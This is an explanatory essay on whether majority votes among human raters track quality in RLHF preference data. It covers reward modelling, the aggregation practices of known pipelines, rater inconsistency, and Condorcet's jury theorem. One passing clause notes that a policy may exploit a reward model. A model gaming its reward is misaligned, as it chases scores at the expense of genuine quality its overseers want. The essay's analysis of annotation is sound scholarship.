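# Whether majority voting among human raters tracks quality in preference data for training AI systems

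## How do human ratings become training data, and where does voting come in?

Preference data record which of two or more outputs to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers use them to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. After that stage alone, it continues a prompt with text like the text it learned from, whether or not the result is helpful. Training on human comparisons then makes it more likely to produce outputs that people prefer. The people who make these comparisons, called raters, annotators or labelers, often disagree. Majority aggregation settles the disagreement by vote, replacing several raters' judgements of the same outputs with the judgement most of them gave.

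The best-known method of training on such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The philosopher Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps. First, raters compare outputs. Second, if more than one rater judged the same outputs, the developer combines their judgements. Third, the developer uses the results to train a reward model, which gives any output a score. Fourth, the developer tunes the language model to produce outputs that score highly. Several of the best-known pipelines mostly skipped the second step.

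### One item, from prompt to policy

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, and later work on chatbots followed their procedure closely. In one of the posts, a man of twenty asks for tips before his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach. A summary written by a person mentions a first date after three years in a relationship. A summary written by a model mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago and includes a question about what to bring. The post is the prompt, and together with the two summaries it makes one item, or judgement task. If a rater picks the model's summary, the training record contains the post, both summaries and a label marking the model's as preferred.

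The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it returns a single number for a prompt and an output. To connect these numbers with raters' choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the score of output y to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

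where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic function. Only the gap between the scores counts. Training searches for scores under which the recorded choices are as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all comparisons of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen output) − r(x, rejected output)).

Suppose the reward model currently scores the model's summary 1.2 and the human writer's 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the model's summary is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. If the rater did prefer it, the loss on this item is 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the rater preferred the other summary, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap by a larger step.

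In the last stage the raters drop out. The model under training, called the policy because reinforcement learning sees it as a probability distribution over outputs, writes summaries of posts. The reward model scores each one, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Stiennon and colleagues did not use the bare score. They maximised

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

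where π is the policy, π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning and β sets the weight of the second term. That term lowers the reward of outputs that the policy now produces far more often than the original model did. It holds the policy near the kind of text that raters had compared, where the scores have some basis. The developer can then collect new comparisons on the new policy's outputs and go round again.

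### Where the vote happens

In explicit voting, several raters judge the same item and the developer keeps the majority label. Stiennon and colleagues tried this on the comparisons that enough of their raters had judged. A single rater's label matched the researchers' own choice 72% of the time, and the most common label among three raters matched it 77% of the time. They still usually collected one label per comparison, so that the same labour covered more comparisons.

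When each item gets only one label, raters don't vote, but fitting the reward model still combines their judgements, which can fairly be called implicit aggregation. Suppose ten raters each judge a different post, and the posts are so alike that the reward model cannot distinguish them. Seven raters prefer the fuller summary and three the shorter one. The total loss is lowest when the predicted probability of preferring the fuller summary equals the observed share, 0.7, which makes the gap between the scores log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The fuller style gets the higher score, and the only effect of the three dissenting judgements is a smaller gap than if all ten raters had agreed. If all ten had judged a single post and the developer had kept only the majority label, the data would show that the fuller summary was preferred but not that three raters disagreed.

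*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats one rater per comparison as the usual practice, since a second would roughly double the cost of annotation. For data with several raters per comparison, it proposes a loss that is fitted only to the majority labels. With one rater per comparison, this loss is identical to the ordinary one.

The comparison with an election also has limits. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that theories of voting usually assume every voter ranks every candidate on a fixed list. In RLHF, each rater judges only a few outputs, only a few raters judge each output, and the reward model must score outputs that nobody has judged. Which raters influence a new output's score therefore depends on which past items the reward model treats as similar, and developers don't choose those raters directly.

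### What known pipelines did

Early developers differed most in how they picked raters. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues chose theirs in reaction to an earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which had used freelance workers and tested them on benchmark items. In that project, the researchers and the raters picked the same output only 44% of the time on one task and 38% on another. (Each choice was among several outputs, so chance agreement was below 50%.) Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the earlier raters had been judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. They therefore trained their own raters, gave them regular feedback, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

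Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that covered sensitive prompts and agreement with the researchers. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine outputs at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons from one person. These comparisons are not independent votes, and when the team shuffled them into the data as if they were, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. The team therefore kept the comparisons from each ranking together in training. They also acknowledge that most comparisons had only one rater because of cost.

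Anthropic, by contrast, let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The team chose raters by spot-checking their writing in conversations with the model, guessing that good writers would also be good judges, and did not filter them by agreement. It hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as much value for money as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Each rater chose between replies in their own conversation, so raters never voted on the same comparison. When the team began selecting raters, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

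Public datasets from 2025 use more raters per item. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 items for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* from more than 6,400 raters, and required a relevant degree for science items and work experience for code. Three to five raters scored each item from −3 (first output much better) to +3 (second much better). The team kept the three scores closest to each other, dropped the item if those differed by more than two points, and rounded their average to a whole number. If five raters give −2, −1, −1, +2 and +3, the last two scores are dropped and the item enters the data as −1, "first output slightly better". This method resembles a majority vote, but it also discards the items on which raters differ most.

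Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, gathered 233,319 comparisons in five countries for Meta, and had at least ten raters judge the outputs for each of about 2,500 of the prompts. They wanted to learn how people's preferences differ, so they used the overlapping ratings to show disagreement. Other recent work uses plain majority votes, often to test a method. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) took the majority vote of three online workers, paid one cent per comparison. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports one majority vote among three non-expert humans and another among four AI judges.

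| Source | Raters per item | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Usually one | 72% between raters; about 73% between raters and researchers |
| Ouyang and colleagues | One for most comparisons | 72.6% between the screened raters; 77.3% in a separate, unscreened group |
| Bai and colleagues | One, the person holding the conversation | About 63% between raters and researchers |
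| Wang and colleagues | Three to five | Weighted kappa of 0.890, after filtering |

The percentages show how often raters chose the same one of two outputs, where random choice would give 50%. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and its weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues attribute their high kappa partly to removing outlying scores and contested items, so it is a better measure of the data they kept than of their raters. Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 61.65% of the time on overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately.

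Part of the disagreement among raters comes from individuals changing their own answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and favoured the same output in 68.0% of 75 cases. The sample is tiny, but raters this inconsistent cannot agree very reliably with anyone else.

### AI judges and automatic checks

Rewards no longer come only from human comparisons. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage of training. A verifiable reward comes from a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes a stage in which the model writes a fix for a piece of software and the reward depends on whether the fixed program passes its tests. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026)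 describes a single stage of this kind that covers mathematics, code, search, and even chat and safety.

Wang and colleagues explain that raters are still needed because nobody can write a test for whether a story is engaging. *Nemotron 3 Super* accordingly has a separate RLHF stage at the end of training. Its reward model is "generative", meaning it writes out its reasoning before it judges. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives two reasons for preferring this type to a Bradley-Terry reward model: it copes better with unfamiliar outputs and is harder for the policy to exploit. The judge still depends on raters. NVIDIA trained it on the *HelpSteer3* comparisons, votes from a public site where people compare chatbots, and artificial safety examples, and rewarded it for matching the recorded preference, which the report labels "ground-truth". In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a judge of this kind then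 compares every pair of outputs that the policy produces for a prompt, so a modest number of human judgements guides a far larger number of machine judgements.

AI judges can also produce the preference data themselves. *TaP* (2025) defends the practice with a comparison on 300 items, in which human raters agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time and with AI judges up to 90.33% of the time. This is evidence that the AI labels resemble human ones, but any errors in the human labels carry over into the comparison. Other projects have the judge work from a rubric, a list of criteria for the given prompt. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write the rubric and another to apply it, and also measures success by whether the verdict matches a recorded preference. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a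 test set for reward models, legal annotators wrote the rubrics, either rules or an AI system scored the answers, and one person checked each resulting pair. The team kept a pair only if the human and automatic verdicts agreed. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) combines several rewards, using the one based on human preference as the main signal and AI-judged quality as an auxiliary one.

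It is harder to establish how the largest closed developers combine their raters' judgments today. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists for annotation.

### Quality and consensus

In all of these pipelines, the training signal ultimately depends on what raters or automatic checks reward. Where it depends on raters, we need to distinguish quality from consensus. Quality is how good an output is by a standard independent of these raters' judgments, such as whether its claims are correct or its program runs. Consensus is what most raters in the pool say, whether or not it matches quality. Bai and colleagues encountered this difference early. They had told raters that lying is not helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and raters often preferred replies with web links that led nowhere. Clicking such a link would have exposed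 it. If nine in ten raters do not click, a vote among ten of them will favour the reply with the dead link more reliably than any single rater does, and a reward model fitted to individual labels will also give that reply the higher score.

The example assumes that one output is better. Coyne notes that raters may have roles other than supplying evidence, such as standing in for the designers or speaking with some authority for the public. If one output is better, the question is when combining raters' judgements, by voting or averaging, identifies that output and when it identifies only what raters tend to agree on.

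## Is there a true quality for raters to find?

A vote can identify the better output only if one output is better by a standard independent of the vote. Whether such a standard exists depends on the question the developer asks raters.

"Is this proof valid?" is a question of fact, and a rater who gets it wrong is still wrong even if every other rater agrees. "Would most people find this joke offensive?" is a question about a community standard. It also has a correct answer, but that answer depends on the community's attitudes, so it may be yes in one country and no in another. "Which tone do you like?" asks for a personal preference. Two raters can answer it differently and both be correct, as long as each reports their own taste accurately.

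The proof has a true quality for raters to find. So does the joke, as long as the raters are only a small part of the community, since they can misjudge what everyone else thinks. A majority vote on the tone shows what most of the raters like, and there is nothing further for them to get right.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Developers rarely say which kind of answer they want from raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles raters could have. In the first, which he calls extension, raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge, so designers can overrule any label they disagree with. In the second, raters supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes, and designers would be irrational to ignore it. In the third, raters have authority. A representative group of the public acts as a "mini-legislature", and its verdict gives designers a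 reason to act even where no answer is correct. Coyne doubts that a lone rater has this authority, but he thinks a random or representative group might if the developer agrees to let it decide.

Each role calls for a different way of collecting judgements:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the designers' own labels, or measure agreement | Majority label |
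| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Measure agreement between raters | Majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence about community standards | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither check fits, because disagreement is expected | Percentage |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither check fits | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is the usual starting point |

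Coyne defends majority labels for factual questions by appealing to Condorcet's jury theorem, which gives conditions under which a majority is more reliable than a single voter. The size of the majority does not measure how correct the answer is, so a proof that seven in ten raters call valid is not 70% valid.

When raters are judging by a community standard, the developer wants to know how the community splits. Suppose 60% of a community would find one joke offensive and 95% would find another offensive. A majority vote of a large enough panel will label both "offensive", and adding raters only makes that result more certain. A small panel can also miss the majority view. Five people drawn at random would label the first joke "not offensive" about 32% of the time. Percentages from a large sample would show that most people object to each joke and that far more object to the second.

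The case for giving the majority authority is based on fairness. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept losing a vote if they have other chances to be in the majority. That argument is weaker for a minority that loses the vote on item after item.

Developers can also defeat their own purpose by mixing the roles, for example by trying to learn a community's standards while dismissing raters who disagree with the designers. Coyne finds milder conflicts in well-known projects. Ouyang and colleagues said they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences as researchers, which is extension. Yet they told raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to follow company policy, the raters' own views or the public's. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why raters so often disagree. He does not test this, but if he is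 right, some apparent disagreements are between people answering different questions.

### The objection that there is no truth to track

Theorists of democracy have long disagreed about whether elections have correct answers. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, cites Duncan Black (1958) and David Miller (1992) for the objection that they often don't, because political choices are about values or preferences. If much of what raters judge also has no correct answer, even a large majority cannot be evidence of quality in those cases.

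Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that much depends on the wording of the question. Asking British voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union invites them to report a preference, while asking whether membership is "better for the UK" invites a judgement that could be mistaken. The 2016 referendum asked what the country "should" do, and whether that has a factual answer depends on how one understands "should" and on whether ethical claims can be true. A developer can likewise ask raters "Which reply do you prefer?" or "Which reply would help a beginner fix this program?" Rewording can direct raters to a fact only if there is one, and someone who denies that one poem can be objectively better than another has no reason to change their mind because the form says "better".

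Another reply is that the correct option is the one that most members of a given group prefer. If voters report what they believe the majority prefers, they can be right or wrong. Votes can also be right or wrong when voters report their own preferences. The majority may then seem correct by definition, but a voter may be mistaken about what they prefer. Dietrich and Spiekermann cite results showing that, under plausible conditions, large groups of such voters are likely to identify what most of their members prefer.

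On this view, raters do have a truth to find, but only about which reply a particular group prefers. Hired raters may differ from a chatbot's users, and knowing which reply a group prefers does not establish whether that reply is accurate.

One topic can also raise both kinds of question. Who won the 2020 US presidential election is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks whether a chatbot should answer that question or decline to take a stance is a matter for democratic input. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter, he thinks developers may use raters as extensions of themselves or as authorities, but should not treat the raters' answers as evidence.

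### Do raters have preferences to report?

A rater can be mistaken about a preference only if they have one, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often don't. They draw on public opinion research, in which Philip Converse found in 1964 that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes, and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A non-attitude carries no information about what the rater values, but a constructed preference carries some. For example, a rater who would choose output A over output B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A.

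Their first evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They report 136 pairs of ratings in which the same rater gave scores at least 15 points apart after nearly identical prompts. The replies were identical in only 65 of these pairs, so in most of the others the rater may have thought one reply was better. A stricter analysis covers 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were the same. One rater scored the same friendly answer to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They examined only inconsistent ratings, so these numbers don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

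The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), contains ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI system are, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests they considered equivalent in meaning. On these pairs, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. Raters as a group scored the reworded reactor request about 15 points lower, so either the wording swayed many of them in the same direction or they saw a real difference between the requests.

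The finding that bears most directly on voting uses another measure of inconsistency. The researchers sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance in random sets of that rater's scores.

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated requests. The researchers then simulated votes among five raters, with a score of 50 as the line between harmful and harmless. They report that filtering out the more inconsistent raters flipped the majority label on 18.6% of requests. The more consistent raters also gave scores 13.2 points higher on average.

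These results show that the majority label depends on who votes. They don't show that the filtered labels are more accurate or closer to people's real preferences, and the consistency measure gives reason to doubt that they are. Suppose one request asks which household items people use to injure themselves, and a second asks the same thing to avoid the risks. Ghafouri and colleagues say elsewhere that raters should judge the second request less harmful. But the more sharply a rater separates the two, the more their scores vary within the theme and the less consistent they tend to look. A rater who gives every request in the theme a 90 looks perfectly consistent. The filter may therefore favour people who condemn whole topics, which could help explain why the "consistent" raters were harsher.

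The simulation also lacks a control that drops raters at random, so it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from inconsistency. Any smaller pool will flip some close votes. In the researchers' breakdown, 17 requests changed label when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did.

On average, raters' scores varied less within themes than across random requests, which suggests that most people had at least somewhat coherent views. The data are also limited in what they can show about RLHF, because *PluriHarms* covers requests rather than AI outputs, and its raters were all based in the United States and judged requests in English. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters in this way would produce a better reward model. Their evidence is strongest for the narrower claim that a single rating may be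 a poor guide to what a person would say next time, even about a greeting.

### When several outputs are acceptable

Raters can have settled views and still see no single best output. A chatbot asked when Malaysia became independent could answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Hidden Consensus* to argue that choosing one winner discards other answers that people also consider valid.

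One study used prompts based on Malaysian online discussions about subjects such as religion, language and work, and had three AI models answer each prompt. Three raters then marked each answer acceptable or unacceptable and gave a reason. They could accept all three answers or none. After filtering, the study had 20 raters, 107 prompts and 321 "preference events", each consisting of one rater's judgements of the three answers to one prompt. On 85 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two of the three answers, so keeping only the most accepted answer would discard at least one other that a majority found acceptable.

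That figure sounds like evidence of widespread agreement on several answers, but raters accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or about 65%. With such a high rate, multiple majorities are likely even if the votes have nothing to do with one another. If each vote is an independent draw with probability p = 0.649 of acceptance, the chance that at least two of three raters accept an answer is

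p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.717.

The chance that at least two of a prompt's three answers reach that threshold is then

0.717³ + 3 × 0.717² × 0.283 ≈ 0.80.

Random votes would therefore produce almost exactly the 79% that the study found.

Chua and colleagues also argue that picking a single winner distorts which answers appear most popular. Answers in position A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although majorities accepted them on 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively. But 44 of the 107 prompts had no unique winner, so these counts depend heavily on how the researchers broke ties. If raters voted independently, accepting answers in every position at the same overall rate, and every tie went to the earlier letter, A would win about 56 prompts, B 31 and C 19. A's lead could therefore come largely from such a tie-breaking rule.

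The raters' written reasons are better evidence that they hold distinct and sensible points of view. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted a practical answer about corporate life. Two also accepted an answer that explained the tension between national identity and the norms of private business. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

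Their logical point holds even without the 79% figure. A record of one winner cannot show that other answers were also acceptable. Whether this loss matters depends on the question. If one acceptable answer is clearer or more accurate than another, a developer who wants the better one has good reason to ask raters to choose. But if the answers differ only in which legitimate viewpoint they take, calling the winner "better" treats a difference in outlook as a difference in quality.

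### Where one label hides a dispute

Majority labels can erase legitimate disagreement even when raters see the same features in a text. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three raters labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In the test set, raters disagreed on 950 posts, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. Raters disagreed on 67.9% of posts labelled offensive, 50.5% of those labelled hate speech and 35.5% of those labelled normal.

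Muhumuza and colleagues take this as a sign that raters draw the line between offence and hatred in different places. The rates alone support this only weakly. "Offensive" is the middle label in severity, so raters who occasionally chose a neighbouring label by mistake would also disagree most about offensive posts.

The words that raters highlighted to justify their labels are more informative. For each pair of raters who labelled the same post differently, the researchers divided the number of words that both had highlighted by the number that at least one had highlighted. The result exceeded one half for 58.2% of the pairs, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. These raters seem to have noticed the same content and judged its severity differently. But the researchers acknowledge that, with only three raters per post, they cannot separate differences in the raters' thresholds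 from ordinary noise.

They then trained classifiers on the data. One trained on majority labels was right on 80.1% of the posts where raters had agreed and 57.9% of those where they had not. Training on vote shares instead barely changed these figures, and a model that predicted individual raters' labels and averaged the predictions did slightly worse on disputed posts, at 54.5%. The researchers conclude that the problem lies in the labels and better training methods cannot fix it.

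But accuracy here appears to mean agreement with the majority label. If two raters say "hate speech" and one says "offensive", a model that answers "offensive" is marked wrong, although the dispute is over whether the majority was right. The models' confidence is more informative. On posts in dispute between hateful and offensive, the classifier trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 0.71 when it was wrong, compared with 0.65 after training on vote shares and 0.50 for the model of individual raters. Hiding the disagreement during training seems to have made the classifier more confident on these posts. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend replacing the choice between "offensive" and "hate speech" with a graded scale of harm, which would record differences of degree directly.

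The minority may sometimes be right. When raters judge whether a post would actually harm the people it targets, members of that group may notice harms that others miss. Coyne therefore recommends a diverse pool of raters for such questions, even if it doesn't match the population's proportions. A simple majority vote could still discard what raters from the targeted group noticed.

### Several questions in one comparison

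A single comparison often combines questions of fact, community standards and personal taste. Coyne notes that even "helpfulness" covers correctness, coherence, complexity and length. For example, one reply about a medicine might give the right dose in a stiff tone, while another gives the wrong dose in a friendly tone. If two of three raters don't know the dose and choose the friendly reply, the majority label marks it as better, and nothing in the record shows that their preference for its tone outweighed its factual error.

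Coyne proposes collecting these judgements separately. A developer could ask people with medical knowledge about the dose and use their majority answer, survey a representative sample about offensiveness and keep the percentage, and set the tone according to its own guidelines. *Safe RLHF* reports higher agreement when raters judged helpfulness and safety separately, which gives this some support, although raters can agree and still be wrong. Separate judgements cost more to collect, and someone must still decide how to weigh them when they conflict. Coyne leaves open whether that decision should extend the designers' views, rest on evidence or belong to representatives of the public.

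## When is a majority right more often than a single rater?

Suppose one of two outputs really is better, and a developer can ask either one rater or several. Condorcet's jury theorem is the classic result on whether asking several helps. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published an essay in 1785 on when the majority of a court or assembly is likely to be right. As Paroush (1998) points out in *Stay away from fair coins*, the essay never states the theorem explicitly. The economist Duncan Black, who doubted that political votes have correct answers, formulated it in 1958 from hypothetical cases that Condorcet had worked through.

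### The theorem

For raters comparing two outputs, the theorem assumes that exactly one output is better and that every rater has the same probability p, called competence, of picking the better one, with p above one half. It also assumes that the raters are independent, so whether one rater is right doesn't change the probability that another is. The developer keeps the label that most raters chose, and the number of raters n is odd, which rules out ties.

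The majority is right if at least (n + 1)/2 raters are right. The probability of this is

P(n) = Σ C(n, h) pʰ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed over h from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h raters out of n. With three raters of competence 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648.

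The theorem draws two conclusions. P(n) rises as n goes from one odd number to the next, and it approaches 1 as n grows without limit. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, also state the reverse case. If p is below one half, P(n) falls towards 0, and if p is exactly one half, it stays there however many people vote. The formula gives these values:

| Competence of each rater | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 11 raters | 101 raters |
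|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.247 | 0.021 |
| 0.51 | 0.510 | 0.515 | 0.519 | 0.527 | 0.580 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.753 | 0.979 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.922 | over 0.999 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.988 | over 0.999 |

Voting thus amplifies whatever tendency the raters already have. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention an argument that we shouldn't expect voters to stay worse than chance for long, because anyone who learned that they were usually wrong could reverse their answers. A developer could also reverse a rater's labels, but only after learning from another source that the rater was usually wrong.

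### Why more raters help

Suppose an odd number of raters have voted and the developer adds two more. The new votes can change the result only if the winning side was ahead by a single vote. In that case, the new raters correct a wrong majority only if both are right, and overturn a correct one only if both are wrong.

At competence 0.6, the majority in such a close vote is right 60% of the time. The newcomers therefore correct the result in 0.4 × 0.6² = 14.4% of close votes and spoil it in 0.6 × 0.4² = 9.6%, for a net gain of 4.8%. With three raters, 72% of votes are close, so going from three raters to five adds 0.72 × 0.048, or about 3.5 percentage points. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, derive the general formula. If n = 2k + 1, then

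P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, k) [p(1 − p)]ᵏ⁺¹ (2p − 1).

If p is neither 0 nor 1, every factor on the right except the last is positive. The last factor is positive exactly when p exceeds one half, so adding two raters helps exactly in that case. The formula also shows that each added pair helps less than the one before. At competence 0.6, the first extra pair adds 4.8 percentage points, the second 3.5 and the third 2.8.

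The conclusion about very large groups follows from the law of large numbers. Each judgement is like the toss of a coin that lands on "right" with probability p. The share of right judgements averages p whatever the size of the group, but it typically strays from that average by about one standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is 0.6, this is about 0.15 for 11 raters and 0.05 for 101. The majority is wrong only if the share falls more than 0.1 below its average, to less than one half. A drop of that size is an ordinary fluctuation with 11 raters, but it is about two standard deviations with 101 and more than six with 1,001.

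In their lecture notes *The Epistemic Approach to Voting* (2026), Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij turn this into a proof in one step. By the law of large numbers, the probability that the share of correct votes differs from p by more than any fixed distance goes to zero as n grows. A wrong majority requires that share to fall more than p − 1/2 below p, so the probability of a wrong majority also goes to zero.

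When p is only slightly above one half, a group must be large for its majority to be reliable. List and Goodin (2001) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy* that when p is 0.51, a majority of 1,001 voters is right only 73.7% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann think almost no real group's majority is nearly certain to be right, mainly because voters share evidence and influences and so make some of the same mistakes.

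### Raters of unequal competence

Raters differ in skill, and in a small group an average competence above one half does not guarantee that the majority is right more often than not. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, give the example of one voter who is always right and two who are right 28% of the time. Their average is 0.52, but the majority is wrong whenever both weak voters err, which has probability 0.72² = 0.5184, so it is right only 48.16% of the time. Conversely, two voters who are right 72% of the time and one who is always wrong have an average of only 0.48, but their majority is right 51.84% of the time.

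These oddities disappear in large groups. Owen and colleagues prove that if average competence stays at a fixed level above one half, the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows, however unevenly competence is spread. For small groups, according to Grofman and colleagues, average competence above about 0.529 guarantees that the majority is right more often than not.

A majority that is right more than half the time can still be right less often than a single rater, depending on who that rater is. If three raters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right 79.2% of the time. That is better than a rater picked at random from the three, who would be right 70% of the time, but worse than the best rater alone.

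For three raters who are all above one half, the majority never does worse than a random member. If their competences are 1/2 + a, 1/2 + b and 1/2 + c, the majority's advantage over the average is

(a + b + c)/6 − 2abc,

which cannot be negative because none of a, b and c exceeds one half. *A nonasymptotic Condorcet jury theorem* (2000) examines the same comparison for larger odd-sized groups, and shows that the result carries over to an odd-sized subset drawn at random from the group.

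Beating the best rater is harder. Suppose a developer has one rater with competence p and adds two with competence q. The newcomers matter only when both disagree with the first rater, and the majority then improves on that rater only if

[q/(1 − q)]² > p/(1 − p).

Suppose two equally accurate raters join one who is right 90% of the time, and all three make errors independently. Their majority vote is right more often than the first rater alone only if each new rater is right more than 75% of the time. The first rater's odds of being right are 9 to 1, and the new raters can improve on that only if their own odds, multiplied together, are higher, which requires each to have odds better than 3 to 1. Adding two raters who are right 60% of the time makes the vote less accurate than the first rater alone.

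Grofman and colleagues note that adding raters who are less accurate than the existing ones can still improve a group, provided that the new raters' average accuracy exceeds one half. That condition is necessary but not sufficient. Three raters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78.4% of the time. Adding two who are each right 65% of the time raises this to 81.0%, but adding two who are each right less than about 60.4% of the time lowers it.

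If a developer keeps adding weaker raters, the majority's accuracy can fall to that of a coin toss, even when every rater is better than chance. Paroush constructs a sequence of voters whose chances of being right are all above one half but fall towards it so fast that the first voter would still probably be right even if all the others disagreed. For example, the chances can begin 0.9, 0.75, 0.634, 0.568, 0.534, with the log odds halving from each rater to the next. In that case, no way of combining the judgements, including majority voting, can be right more than 90% of the time.

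Majority voting does much worse than that. The majority is correct 86.5% of the time among the first three raters, about 57% among the first 101 and about 51% among the first 10,001. However many raters are added, right votes are expected to outnumber wrong ones by only about 1.8, while random fluctuations in the count keep growing. The early raters' votes are still informative, but when every vote counts equally, the noise from later raters outweighs them. Weighting raters by competence would avoid this, if the developer knew their competence.

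Paroush shows that a fixed minimum above one half prevents this failure. If every voter's competence is at least 0.51, say, the majority still approaches certainty. Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, find the exact condition for independent voters, leaving aside groups made up almost entirely of people who are practically always right or always wrong. The majority approaches certainty if and only if

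(average competence − 1/2) × √n

grows without limit. The expected lead of right votes over wrong ones is proportional to n times the average's distance from one half, while random fluctuations grow only with √n. The condition says that the lead must outgrow the fluctuations. It can do so even if new voters' competence declines towards one half, provided the decline is slow enough.

### Drawing raters from a pool

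Paroush's example depends on recruiting the best raters first and keeping them as weaker ones join. Many labelling projects could instead draw a fresh group from the same pool for each item. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that Berend and Sapir (2005) found that larger groups again do better under this arrangement, as long as everyone in the pool has competence above one half.

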